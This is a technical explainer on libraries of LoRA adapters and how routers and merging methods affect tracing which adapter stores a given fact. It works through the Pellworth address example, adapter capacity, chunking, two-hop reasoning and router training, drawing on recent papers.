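# Learned routing among LoRA adapters and the problem of tracing where facts are stored

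## Adapters, routers and what it means for a fact to be stored in one of them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The facts it can state depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. After training, the weights stay fixed, and they contain nothing about later events or an organisation's private files. To add this information, the organisation can paste the missing documents into each prompt, retrain the whole model at great expense, or attach a small set of new weights and train only those. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a widely used way to train such a set. The attached weights are called a LoRA adapter, or simply an adapter, and the pretrained model is called the base model.

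Organisations can end up with many adapters for one base model, such as one for each department's files or one for each month's news. Such a collection is called an adapter library. It needs a router, a rule or small network that gives each adapter a weight for a given input. Some routers need no training because they work directly from the adapters or from stored examples. A learned router has its own parameters, which are set by training. The difference matters when someone needs to trace a fact the model states to the adapter that holds it.

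### The LoRA update

Language models of this kind consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Both do most of their work by multiplying a vector x by a weight matrix W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave W frozen and add a second term:

output = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands those into d numbers. The adapter's rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

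A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, the adapter's two matrices, A and B, each have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries, so the adapter has 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer than the matrix it modifies. The number of entries in the adapter is proportional to its rank.

These savings make large libraries practical. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because they share one base model, a hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An operator can also merge an adapter into the model by adding BA to W, and later subtract BA to recover the original W. Merging several adapters at once makes facts harder to trace, because the result is a single matrix with nothing to show which part of the sum came from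 which adapter.

Rank also limits how much an adapter can store. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of ranks from 2 to 1,024 on invented names and phone numbers and on deliberately false statements about the world. At any fixed rank, recall fell as the number of items grew, and fell sooner at low ranks. A large body of facts therefore needs a bigger adapter or several adapters with a router to choose among them.

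### Routing among adapters

The usual design for a learned router comes from the mixture of experts (MoE). In an MoE layer, several small feedforward networks, called experts, replace the single feedforward network of an ordinary block. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement and adapts it so that each data owner can train a separate expert. The router is a matrix W_r with one row for each expert. Multiplying W_r by the token's vector x gives one score per expert. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the outputs of the few highest-scoring experts in proportion to their weights. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su and colleagues, 2024) interprets each row of W_r as a "prototype" of its expert, so an expert gets more weight the better x lines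 up with its row.

With adapters as the experts, the layer computes

output = Wx + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) BᵢAᵢx, where g(x) = softmax(W_r x) for a learned router.

*ReMix* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) states the formula in this form, with a separate router matrix in every layer, and *SAMoRA* (2026) has the same sum over adapters. The base model's term Wx is always present at full strength, whatever the router does. A training-free router fits the same formula and differs only in how it gets g, which it may compute, for example, from the adapters' own matrices or from examples of the text on which each adapter trained.

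Suppose the router gives three adapters the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Soft routing multiplies each adapter's update by its weight and adds up all three, or just the top two if the layer keeps two. Hard routing applies only the top adapter, at full strength.

*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separately trained adapter learned its task at a strength of one, but a soft router applies it at 0.67 or less and mixes in pieces of other adapters. Its effect in the mixture therefore differs from what its trainer measured. The paper's tests used mathematics, medical questions and similar benchmarks, so they do not show how often the change in strength prevents an adapter from producing a stored fact. But the same concern applies to facts, because an adapter that gives a phone number correctly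 by itself may not do so at two-thirds strength.

Soft routing can come close to hard routing. When Qiu and colleagues examined an existing soft-routing method with eight adapters in each layer, they often found that in the deeper layers one weight was near one and the other seven were near zero. Molavi and colleagues also found most of the weight on a single adapter in normalised soft mixtures. This makes the weights for a single input easier to interpret, but it does not tie a fact to one adapter, because the dominant adapter can differ from one input to the next.

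### How often the router chooses

Routers also differ in how often they select adapters. The system in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) computes one set of weights for a dialogue and uses it in every layer. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) selects once per query at each layer and keeps that selection for all the tokens. The Arrow method of Ostapenko and colleagues selects afresh for every token at every layer. Arrow needs no router training, so fine-grained routing does not require a learned router. Learned routers can also be coarse, like the trained classifier Ostapenko and colleagues also tried, which reads the whole input and sets one group of weights for the entire model.

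The number of selections grows quickly. D Souza and colleagues attach adapters to two attention matrices in each of the 32 blocks of LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. That gives 64 places where a router can act. ("Per layer" in this literature often means per place of this kind, and not per block.)

| Routing | Selections for a 20-token answer |
|---|---|
| Once per query, shared by all layers | 1 |
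| Once per query at each of 64 places | 64 |
| For every token at each of 64 places | 1,280 |

Each token of the question passes through the same places and adds 64 selections. Under soft routing, each selection is a list of weights, so routing among ten adapters can produce up to 12,800 weights for one short answer.

An engineer can record all of these numbers to see which adapters acted, but not whether those adapters supplied the fact. Most tokens in a sentence about a company's address serve a grammatical function, and an adapter can score highly on them without contributing the street name. Shi and colleagues found that text from a given domain tends to activate the matching expert, but that the expert trained on general public text is also active much of the time, and that the combination changes from layer to layer. Someone who only counted activations would credit the public expert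 with a lot of specialist knowledge. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) avoids this by locating the neurons that matter most for a type of knowledge and then identifying the experts that contain them. It lists the most frequently routed experts separately.

### Three senses of "this adapter holds this fact"

People who ask where a fact is stored can mean at least three different things.

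A fact's training origin is the adapter that was trained on a document containing the fact. If the training records are complete, it can be identified from them without running the model. That adapter may not have learned the fact, since an adapter past its capacity loses some of what it was trained on.

An adapter is sufficient for a fact if the base model outputs the fact with only that adapter active.

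Necessity is also defined by behaviour, but starting from the full system. An adapter is necessary for a fact if the system outputs the fact with the adapter in place but not after the adapter is removed.

In an invented example, a manufacturer called Pellworth moves its head office from Bristol to 40 Mill Lane, Leeds. An engineer trains one adapter on the company's public notices, including the announcement of the move, and another on its supplier contracts. If the new address appears nowhere else, the notices adapter holds it in all three senses. If the contracts also carry the new letterhead, or the base model is recent enough that its pretraining data included Pellworth's updated website, the notices adapter may hold the address in some senses but not others.

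| What can supply the new address | Notices adapter: training origin | Notices adapter: sufficient | Notices adapter: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notices adapter only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Either the notices adapter or the contracts adapter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Either the notices adapter or the base model | Yes | Yes, but so is almost any adapter | No |
| The notices adapter for the street, the contracts adapter for the city | Yes | No | Yes |

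When the contracts adapter also supplies the address, both adapters are sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so an engineer who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither contains the address. If the base model already gives the address, even an adapter trained on cake recipes passes the sufficiency test, so the test is informative only when the base model fails it alone. An address split between adapters is the difficult case for routing. A router trained together with its adapters can produce such a split, because training rewards the combined answer and doesn't require any one adapter to give it alone.

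Such duplicates are common inside base models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that still let a model complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In two models of about eight billion parameters, most of the facts they explored had at least one alternative sufficient set of layers. They studied layers rather than adapters, but in both cases a component can be sufficient without being necessary if a backup exists.

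A model may use different components to recall the same fact depending on how the question is asked. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked models for the same facts, such as the cities where companies have their headquarters, in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of components that was necessary, sufficient and specific to that combination, and they found such sets across the models and datasets they tried. In one model, on a dataset of countries' official languages, switching off a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 per cent. These are again parts of a base model, and adapters may not divide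 in the same way. Still, a careful claim about Pellworth's address would name the question format. The notices adapter is sufficient for answering "Where is Pellworth's head office?", but it would have to be tested separately on a multiple-choice version.

### Who needs the answer

Which sense matters depends on the job. Someone correcting a fact needs to find every sufficient adapter. If Pellworth moves again and the engineer retrains only the notices adapter, the contracts adapter can still produce Mill Lane whenever the router gives it a high weight.

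Deleting a data owner's material depends on knowing which adapter was trained on it. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for deletion: data protection law such as the European Union's GDPR, authors who opt out, and copyright claims. Its method trains one adapter on each partition of the data, so a deletion requires retraining only that adapter. Shi and colleagues similarly promise that removing an expert removes all influence of its owner's data, though the model may still produce some of the same text. They took a model that had never seen their mathematics collection and prompted it with the openings of 10,000 documents from that collection. It reproduced 0.1 per cent of the documents, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation. With the mathematics expert included, the figure was 0.7 per cent.

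Access control needs a stricter check. In a hospital example from Fleshman and colleagues, a cardiologist and a finance clerk both ask what an average cardiac visit costs, and the system answers each using only the adapters that person may use. This protects a patient's record only if no adapter, mixture of adapters or base model available to the clerk is sufficient to produce it. *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) rules out training a router across protected collections in strict settings, because someone with access to the router might extract information about the data from it. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), each adapter instead encodes an access policy, such as full disclosure or masking of personal details, and a user's key determines which applies. An auditor who knows which adapter was active then knows the rule behind an answer, but not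 necessarily the documents behind it.

Explaining an error mostly means finding which adapters were necessary for it. If the model wrongly sends a customer to Bristol, the engineer wants to know which adapter's removal would have changed that answer. If two adapters carry the same mistake, the answer will change only when the engineer removes both.

These needs conflict with the reasons for using a learned router. A learned router can fit its weights to the data and combine adapters differently for each token, and Shi and colleagues credit this kind of selective mixing with much of their model's advantage over earlier ways of combining separately trained models. But such mixing can also spread a fact over several adapters, and the router may need retraining when the library changes. Facts are easier to trace when each body of facts has its own adapter and only one adapter is applied at a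 time, but then selecting the wrong adapter can lose the fact altogether. Back and colleagues stored each of 15 research papers in its own adapter and found that selection by text similarity could do worse than one adapter holding all the papers. Whether a router is trained does not by itself determine how traceable the facts are. Shi and colleagues train their router's parameters and still know which owner's data went into each expert, because the experts never train together. No published experiment seems to hold the adapters and the facts fixed and compare how traceable the facts are under a learned router and an untrained one, so arguments for either must rely on evidence about its separate components.

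## Giving each body of facts its own adapter, and what the separation costs

An engineer can decide in advance where each fact is stored by dividing the text into parts and training a separate adapter on each. The training records then show which adapter was trained on a given fact, but that adapter may not have learned it, and the router may not select that adapter. Dividing the text into smaller parts makes each part easier to learn, but it also makes selection harder because the router has more adapters to choose from.

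### From a document to an adapter

Adapters learn little from raw text alone. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, split each document into 64-word chunks and had the base model write question-and-answer pairs about them. They trained an adapter on the pairs, computing the loss (the error that training reduces) only on the answers. They then tested the model without showing it the document and scored its answers by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. These adapters scored about 0.19 to 0.26, while adapters trained on the plain text scored close to the base model. When the training examples also included the source passage, the model could copy the answer from the prompt instead of storing it in the adapter, and the score was only about 0.11 to 0.13.

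Adding summaries and rewrites to the question-and-answer pairs used for training can improve results. Back and colleagues tested this on PaperQA, a set of 450 questions about the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers. The questions cover specific facts, how ideas relate, and the structure of the argument, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.19 after training on the original text, 5.89 after training on 40 question-and-answer pairs, and 6.82 after training on the original, the pairs, eight summaries and four rewrites. Qwen3-8B gained less, going from 4.59 on the original text to 5.66 at best. Back and colleagues acknowledge that question-and-answer training may do better partly because it resembles the test.

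The engineer then freezes the adapter and records what went into it. It is safer to store the exact text that reached the model, after any cutting, than a list of source documents. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) learned this from a mistake they describe in *Mostly Reading*. They trained one adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using software that by default cut every training example to 1,024 tokens. Because the article came first in each example, the cut removed every answer for 44 per cent of the documents. The software raised no error, and a list of source documents would have shown those documents as learned.

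The record also needs the exact version of the base model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) sampled 80 public adapters and found that only 7.5 per cent both matched their declared base model and had an update large enough to have any effect. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. Another changed the weights so little that the model behaved as if the adapter were absent.

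Even a correctly trained adapter may have learned something other than its document. After fixing the length error, Pulici and colleagues compared each article's own adapter with adapters trained on unrelated articles. With the article in the prompt, an unrelated adapter gave 82 per cent of the improvement over the base model that the article's own adapter gave. On fill-in-the-blank sentences without the article, it gave 2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement with the article in the prompt therefore came from a general skill that every adapter had learned, extracting answers from a supplied text. The effect of stored facts appeared only in the fill-in-the-blank test, where an article's own adapter raised recall by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model had probably seen Wikipedia already, which left less to gain.

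### How much one adapter can hold

Since rank limits storage, an engineer needs to know which rank makes the best use of its parameters. Back and colleagues measured this with their invented phone numbers and false statements, two datasets called PhoneBook and CounterFact. A PhoneBook answer counts only if every character is right. At each rank, they increased the material from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and noted the largest amount, T_max, at which the score stayed above a chosen threshold. They then divided by the number of trained parameters:

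efficiency = T_max / number of parameters

Efficiency peaked at low ranks, typically around rank 4. Higher-rank adapters stored more in total but less per parameter. The size of this effect is uncertain because the tests stopped at 20,000 tokens. If the largest adapters were still above the threshold at that point, the formula underestimates their capacity.

Adapters stored more when attached to the feedforward parts of the model than to the attention parts, and they generally did better on the first 16 layers than on the last 16. Some of these partial placements failed to train at low rank, so Back and colleagues attached adapters throughout the model in their main experiments.

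If small adapters are more efficient, several of them should store more facts than one large adapter of the same total size. Back and colleagues tested this on 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook. They trained one rank-32 adapter on all the data, and eight rank-4 adapters, with the same total number of trained parameters, on 8,000 tokens each. Under oracle routing, where the correct adapter is always selected, the eight small adapters kept high accuracy. The large adapter lost accuracy because the data exceeded its capacity. Accuracy also dropped when the whole phone book was put in the prompt instead.

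This result depends on selection as much as on storage. Eight rank-4 updates can be combined into a single rank-32 update, so the large adapter could in principle have represented the sum of all eight. But it could not switch off the seven-eighths of its contents that were irrelevant to a question. The oracle did that for the small adapters, so they needed no selection method of their own. For a phone book, an index from names to adapters could replace the oracle, but an index that lists every name could just as easily list the phone numbers.

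### When the system has to choose

Documents rarely come with such an index. The text-similarity search that Back and colleagues used on PaperQA turns the question and each document into an embedding vector, then selects the adapter for the document whose vector is closest to the question's. This could do worse than using a single adapter for all 15 papers because the search can select the wrong adapter. A single adapter avoids that risk, even if it has learned each paper less well.

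Larger collections can reverse this result. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained one rank-64 adapter per document on several collections and used a real search system to select among them. On FinQA, a set of calculation questions about 380 company earnings reports, the single best-matching adapter scored 34.5 per cent, against 13.0 for one adapter trained on all the reports. On TechQA, with 496 technical support notes, the scores were 57.4 and 40.0. PaperQA's 15 introductions average fewer than 1,000 tokens each, whereas these collections total about 392,000 and 748,000 tokens. The result probably reversed because a single adapter could hold most of the small collection but not the large ones, where its limited capacity lowered scores more than selection errors did.

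A related document's adapter is not a safe fallback. Pulici and colleagues took 30 articles whose own adapters were missing from the library and used the adapter of the most similar available article instead. On the fill-in-the-blank test, the base model alone recalled 0.422 of the missing words, compared with 0.414 with the similar article's adapter and 0.507 with the article's own. With so few articles, the test could have missed a real benefit, but it gives no sign that a similar article's adapter supplies part of the fact.

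Back and colleagues also checked whether a different kind of router would do better than embedding search, comparing it with Arrow, SpectR and LAG, three training-free routers that work from the adapters' own weights. Each adapter held one chunk of a document. NarrativeQA has open questions about long stories, with answers scored by ROUGE-L (multiplied by 100 here). QuALITY has four-option multiple-choice questions about long articles, scored by percentage correct.

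| Router | NarrativeQA, top adapter | NarrativeQA, top three merged | QuALITY, top adapter | QuALITY, top three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 21.9 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| SpectR | 19.4 | 21.3 | 35.6 | 42.1 |
| LAG | 18.3 | 21.3 | 36.3 | 41.7 |
| Embedding search | 19.1 | 21.2 | 37.8 | 42.4 |

Arrow was the best router on NarrativeQA with a single adapter and the worst on QuALITY. Merging three adapters removed almost all the differences between routers on NarrativeQA. The comparison has no oracle, and a question about a whole story may have no single correct adapter, so the scores rank the routers but don't measure how often each one selected well.

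The table also has no learned routers. Back and colleagues left them out because of the two familiar objections, lost traceability and the need for retraining, but they did not test either one.

### Merging several adapters

A system that is unsure which adapter to use can merge several. There is more than one way to do this, and much of the difference in results comes from the strength at which each adapter ends up acting. For N adapters with updates BᵢAᵢ, three simple methods give:

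| Method | Combined update | Strength of each adapter's own update when N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Σᵢ BᵢAᵢ | 1 |
| Scaled concatenation | (1/N) Σᵢ BᵢAᵢ | 1/3 |
| Averaging the matrices A and B separately | (1/N²) (Σᵢ Bᵢ)(Σⱼ Aⱼ) | 1/9 |

Concatenating three adapters keeps each one at full strength, so the total change to the model can be three times what any one adapter was trained to make. Averaging the A and B matrices separately instead introduces updates that no training produced. Multiplying the two averages gives nine products, of which only three are the adapters' own updates. The other six are cross terms such as B₁A₂, which combines the first adapter's output matrix with the second's input matrix.

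Two other methods are designed to reduce conflicts between adapters. TIES sets the smallest entries of each adapter to zero, finds the sign with the greater total magnitude at each position, and averages only the entries that have that sign. DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

Back and colleagues merged the three best-matching adapters for each PaperQA question. TIES did best and came close to the single adapter trained on all the papers. Averaging was slightly behind, and DARE did worse, probably because random deletion destroys exact details. Plain concatenation failed, mostly because the sum of the adapters was too large. Dividing the sum by three raised performance to about the level of averaging.

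A scaling error can look like a limit of merging. Pulici and colleagues at first averaged A and B separately, which cut each adapter's own update to 1/N² of its trained strength. Their scores fell smoothly as they merged more documents, and they attributed the decline to merging itself. The decline disappeared when they instead divided each sum by √N, which leaves each update at 1/N of its trained strength. Back and colleagues give the 1/N² formula for their averaging method. However, both teams used the PEFT library, whose own merge applies the √N scaling according to Pulici and colleagues, so the published formula may not match the code that Back and colleagues ran.

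Merging many adapters hurts performance even when they are scaled correctly. Back and colleagues used TIES to merge between one and five adapters, including only those the questions needed, and performance fell with each addition. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found a much steeper drop with adapters chosen by search. The FinQA score fell from 34.5 with one adapter to 4.9 with three, and the TechQA score fell from 57.4 to 23.5. The base model scored 2.9 and 21.1 without any document, so the merged adapters added almost nothing. Larger ranks did not help, and the four merging methods they compared scored within about one point of each other.

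Pulici and colleagues found the same loss in the facts themselves. Merges of 16 or more adapters kept only 12 to 16 per cent of the improvement that the separate adapters gave on the fill-in-the-blank test, while a single adapter trained on all the group's documents kept 94 per cent. With the document in the prompt, the merges kept 87 to 89 per cent of the improvement, so anyone who tested them only that way would have thought they had retained the facts.

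One possible cause is that every document adapter also contains the same general skill of answering questions, and a merge adds that skill several times. To avoid this, *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) first trains one shared adapter for the task, then freezes it and trains the document adapters on top of it. At inference, the system applies the shared adapter once and merges only the document adapters. *Latent Merger* (2026) instead trains a small module to combine several documents' adapters into one of fixed rank, and reports better answers than standard merging on questions that involve several documents. However, an engineer can no longer switch off one document inside the combined adapter and would have to merge again without it.

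Merging also complicates the test for necessity. When three adapters are averaged, each has one-third strength. If the engineer removes one and averages again, the other two rise to one-half. A changed answer might then come from the missing adapter or from the greater strength of the others. Under simple averaging, the engineer can avoid this by still dividing by three. Under TIES, removing an adapter can also change which sign is chosen at each position, and therefore which parts of the remaining adapters are used.

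### Long documents cut into chunks

When one long document is split across several adapters, the system must select adapters without an oracle, and merging them reduces performance. Back and colleagues compared one adapter per document with one adapter per chunk, using embedding search to select the chunk adapters and TIES to merge them. For the scores below, the model answered without seeing the text.

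| Base model | NarrativeQA: single adapter | NarrativeQA: top chunk | NarrativeQA: top three merged | QuALITY: single adapter | QuALITY: top chunk | QuALITY: top three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.8 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 33.2 | 32.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 46.3 |

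The single adapter did better on NarrativeQA with every base model. On QuALITY, merging three chunk adapters beat the single adapter with both Qwen models and matched it with Llama-3.1-8B. Back and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions, which often need evidence from distant parts of a story in NarrativeQA and more often depend on one passage in QuALITY. Merging three chunk adapters usually beat selecting one, even though merging had only hurt performance in tests where the correct adapter was known. When the router is unreliable, the better chance of including the right chunk can outweigh the interference from merging.

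The comparison did not hold size constant, since the single adapters had rank 16 and the chunk adapters rank 4. A 16,000-token story makes about nine chunks, with a combined rank of 36, so on NarrativeQA the chunk adapters did worse despite having more than twice as many parameters in total. The chunks also overlapped, by 200 tokens in 2,048 for NarrativeQA and 77 in 768 for QuALITY, so about a ninth of each text went into two adapters. Either adapter may be enough to recall a fact from an overlapping stretch, in which case neither is necessary. The same was true of the Pellworth address, which appeared in both the notices and the contracts.

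Back and colleagues also tried documents of more than 100,000 tokens. On LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.7 per cent with three merged chunk adapters and 23.3 per cent with a single adapter. Qwen3-8B scored 30.0 per cent with either. The test covered only 30 documents, so if each had one question, the difference for the smaller model would be four answers.

Combining adapters with the full text gave the best results. With Qwen3-8B on QuALITY, three merged adapters and the article in the prompt scored 76.3, against 72.9 for the article alone. This gain is weak evidence of where the facts are stored, because unrelated adapters also helped Pulici and colleagues' model read a supplied article, and Back and colleagues did not test unrelated adapters here.

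### Questions that need two facts

Suppose one adapter holds the fact that Pellworth's main supplier is a firm called Orrin Castings, and another holds the fact that Orrin Castings is based in Hull. Answering "Where is Pellworth's main supplier based?" requires both facts, which makes it a two-hop question. The router may not select the second adapter, because the question never mentions Orrin Castings. Even if both adapters are active, the model might fail to connect the facts.

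Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) make a mathematical argument for this second problem in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to pause work on new ways of recycling LoRA adapters. They analyse a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which attends equally to all earlier tokens. The model's internal weights are random and fixed, and training changes only the final matrix W, which turns a vector of features into a score for each possible answer. The layer is extremely wide, so a lack of storage space is not the obstacle.

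Let φ₁ be the features of the prompt "Pellworth, main supplier". Chen and colleagues show that the smallest rank-one update that replaces the old answer with the new one is

ΔW₁ = (new answer − old answer) φ₁ᵀ / ‖φ₁‖²

Each answer is a vector with a one in its own position and zeros elsewhere. In LoRA notation, B is the difference between the answers and A is φ₁ᵀ / ‖φ₁‖², where φ₁ is the features of the prompt the update was made for. The update makes exactly the intended change on that prompt. On another prompt with features ψ, it makes the same change multiplied by s₁ = φ₁ᵀψ / ‖φ₁‖², which measures how much the two prompts have in common.

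The second adapter works in the same way for "Orrin Castings, based in". On the two-hop question, the two adapters together add

s₁ (Orrin Castings − old supplier) + s₂ (Hull − old location)

If s₁ is 0.5 and s₂ is 0.4, the score for Orrin Castings rises by 0.5 and the score for Hull by 0.4, so, other things being equal, the model answers with the supplier's name. The first adapter's output never becomes the second adapter's input.

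Changing the weights does not solve this. If a router doubled the strength of the second adapter, Hull would score highest. But if that adapter also holds the fact that another firm, Tarn Forge, is based in Derby, it raises the scores of Hull and Derby equally, because the question names neither firm. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to concatenation, averaging, Arrow and larger libraries, since all produce the same kind of weighted sum.

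The proof applies only to a simple model that has no later layer to do a second lookup and has to answer at once. A real language model has dozens of layers, so an early layer could in principle find Orrin Castings and a later one could use it to look up Hull. A real model can also write down the intermediate name and continue from there. The proof gives a reason to expect trouble in full-sized models, but only experiments can show whether it occurs.

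Chen and colleagues ran such experiments on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They made 100 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a place, and trained one adapter on each link. Some chains used invented names and others used real names in false combinations. When the models had both adapters and were told to reason step by step, their accuracy on the two-hop questions stayed below 10 per cent. An adapter trained directly on the two-hop answers scored 100 per cent.

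In an appendix, Chen and colleagues also report training a single adapter on both links together, which scored between 0 and 10.9 per cent. They mention step-by-step prompting only for the combined adapters, so the conditions may have differed, but the failure does not seem to come mainly from the separation. The mathematical argument supports this, because one adapter that contains both updates adds the same mixture of answers. An engineer who puts Pellworth's contracts and supplier directory into one adapter makes selection easier but should not expect the two facts to connect.

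Training on examples of the reasoning did help. Chen and colleagues added two-hop questions about other, invented people to both adapters' training data, with the intermediate step written out in each answer. Under Arrow, accuracy on the real-name chains rose to between 73.5 and 95.1 per cent. It stayed below 12 per cent when the examples left out the intermediate step. Examples that used partly different relations still gave 43.1 to 92.2 per cent, so the adapters did not need to see the exact type of question in advance. Accuracy was lower, at 5.1 to 64.7 per cent, when the test chains used invented names and the training examples used real ones.

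Uniformly averaging the two adapters reached only 2 to 14.7 per cent with the worked examples that helped Arrow most. A plausible reason is that Arrow chooses again for each token, while the average is fixed in advance. Once the model has written the spouse's name, the rest of the task resembles a one-hop question, and Arrow can switch to the other adapter.

Related work suggests that a model has more trouble reasoning from a fact in an adapter than from a fact in the prompt. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) studied adapters that a second network, a hypernetwork, produces directly from a text instead of by ordinary training. When the adapter supplied the first fact, the model gave the intermediate name 97 per cent of the time and the final answer only 0.25 per cent, which is the error expected from the mathematical argument. When the prompt supplied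 the first fact and the adapter the second, the model answered correctly in 55.25 per cent of cases. The base model combined its own knowledge well with facts in the prompt, in either order.

Writing out the intermediate step makes the facts easier to trace, as well as improving accuracy. The complete answer needs two adapters, so testing one adapter at a time won't find one that produces it. If the model writes "Pellworth's main supplier is Orrin Castings" before it answers "Hull", the engineer can test each statement separately and assign it to its own adapter.

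### Choosing the size of the parts

The smallest unit an engineer can switch off, delete or retrain is the part of the data stored in one adapter. With one adapter for 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook, an engineer can trace a fault only to the whole book. Eight adapters narrow this to 8,000 tokens and 32 adapters to 2,000, but the router must then choose among 32 candidates. With smaller parts, more questions also need several adapters at once, and both merging and two-hop reasoning lose accuracy on these questions. Total storage grows too, unless the rank falls in proportion to the size of the parts. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) identifies storage as a major drawback of keeping one adapter for every document.

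An adapter's capacity limits how much material it can cover, and an engineer can find that limit by training an adapter on increasing amounts of the actual material and noting where recall without the text begins to fall. Below that limit, it makes sense to group documents that people often ask about together, as long as they share an owner and access rules. Pulici and colleagues found that one rank-8 adapter could serve as many as 32 articles with little loss, but the engineer has to retrain it whenever the group changes and can trace a fact only to the group. If Pellworth's notices and contracts have different owners, they need separate adapters even when a joint one would answer better, because removing one owner's material from a joint adapter would require retraining on the other's.

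Chunk boundaries matter as well as chunk size. Overlapping chunks help keep passages intact, but they put the same facts in two adapters. Splitting at the ends of documents or sections avoids most of this duplication. The training record should list any remaining overlap so that an engineer who corrects a fact knows to correct it in both adapters.

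## Training a router and how it can spread a fact over several adapters

Unlike the selection methods described so far, a learned router needs training on the library. An engineer can train the router and the adapters together on one pool of text, or train the adapters first, freeze them, and then train only the router. This choice determines how much the engineer still knows about where a fact is stored.

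### Joint training

In joint training, the adapters begin empty and belong to no particular document or department. For each token, a layer computes Wx + Σᵢ gᵢBᵢAᵢx as before, and training works out how each number in the layer should change to reduce the loss on the model's next-token prediction. Let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, meaning the direction of change that would increase the loss fastest. Then:

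gradient for Bᵢ = gᵢ e (Aᵢx)ᵀ

gradient for gᵢ = eᵀBᵢAᵢx

The weight gᵢ multiplies the gradients for both Aᵢ and Bᵢ, so the router controls how much each adapter learns from each token. If two adapters have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both learn from the token, the first more strongly. An adapter with a weight of zero learns nothing from it. The gradient for gᵢ is negative when adapter i's output lowers the loss, so training shifts weight towards adapters that already help.

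An adapter that happens to be slightly better at the start gets more weight from the router, so it learns more and then gets still more weight. This can make LoRA mixtures settle quickly. *LD-MoLE* (2025), which trains a router and adapters jointly, reports that the pattern of active adapters forms early in training and then stays largely fixed. Unless training corrects for this, a router may end up using only a few adapters.

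The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which engineers add to the prediction loss. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, give the standard form:

balancing loss = α N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight it gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts are used equally, each fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, so the sum is 0.25 and the loss is α. If one expert gets every token at a weight near one, the loss is about 4α. With α at 0.01, a common setting, the penalty is small, but it applies throughout training.

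Joint training doesn't require labels assigning each text to an adapter, but all the text must be in one place at the same time, so data owners who cannot share their files cannot use it.

### Training only the router

When the adapters already exist, the router needs only enough examples to learn which adapter suits which input. Molavi and colleagues built a hard-routed system this way. They first trained five adapters separately, on school mathematics, science questions, medical questions, reading comprehension and grammar. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers an automatic check found correct. They then froze the adapters, collected worked answers from each, and trained a router to predict the text of those answers.

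With hard routing, the selected adapter acts at a strength of one, and a small change in the router's scores usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the router gets no gradient from the loss. Molavi and colleagues address this with a straight-through estimator. The model computes its output using the hard selection, but training computes the router's gradient as if the model had used the softmax weights.

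The router needed little training data. On a base model with three billion parameters, average accuracy was 70.2 per cent with 750 prompts per dataset, 72.1 with 1,000, and 73.0 with all 30,573 available prompts.

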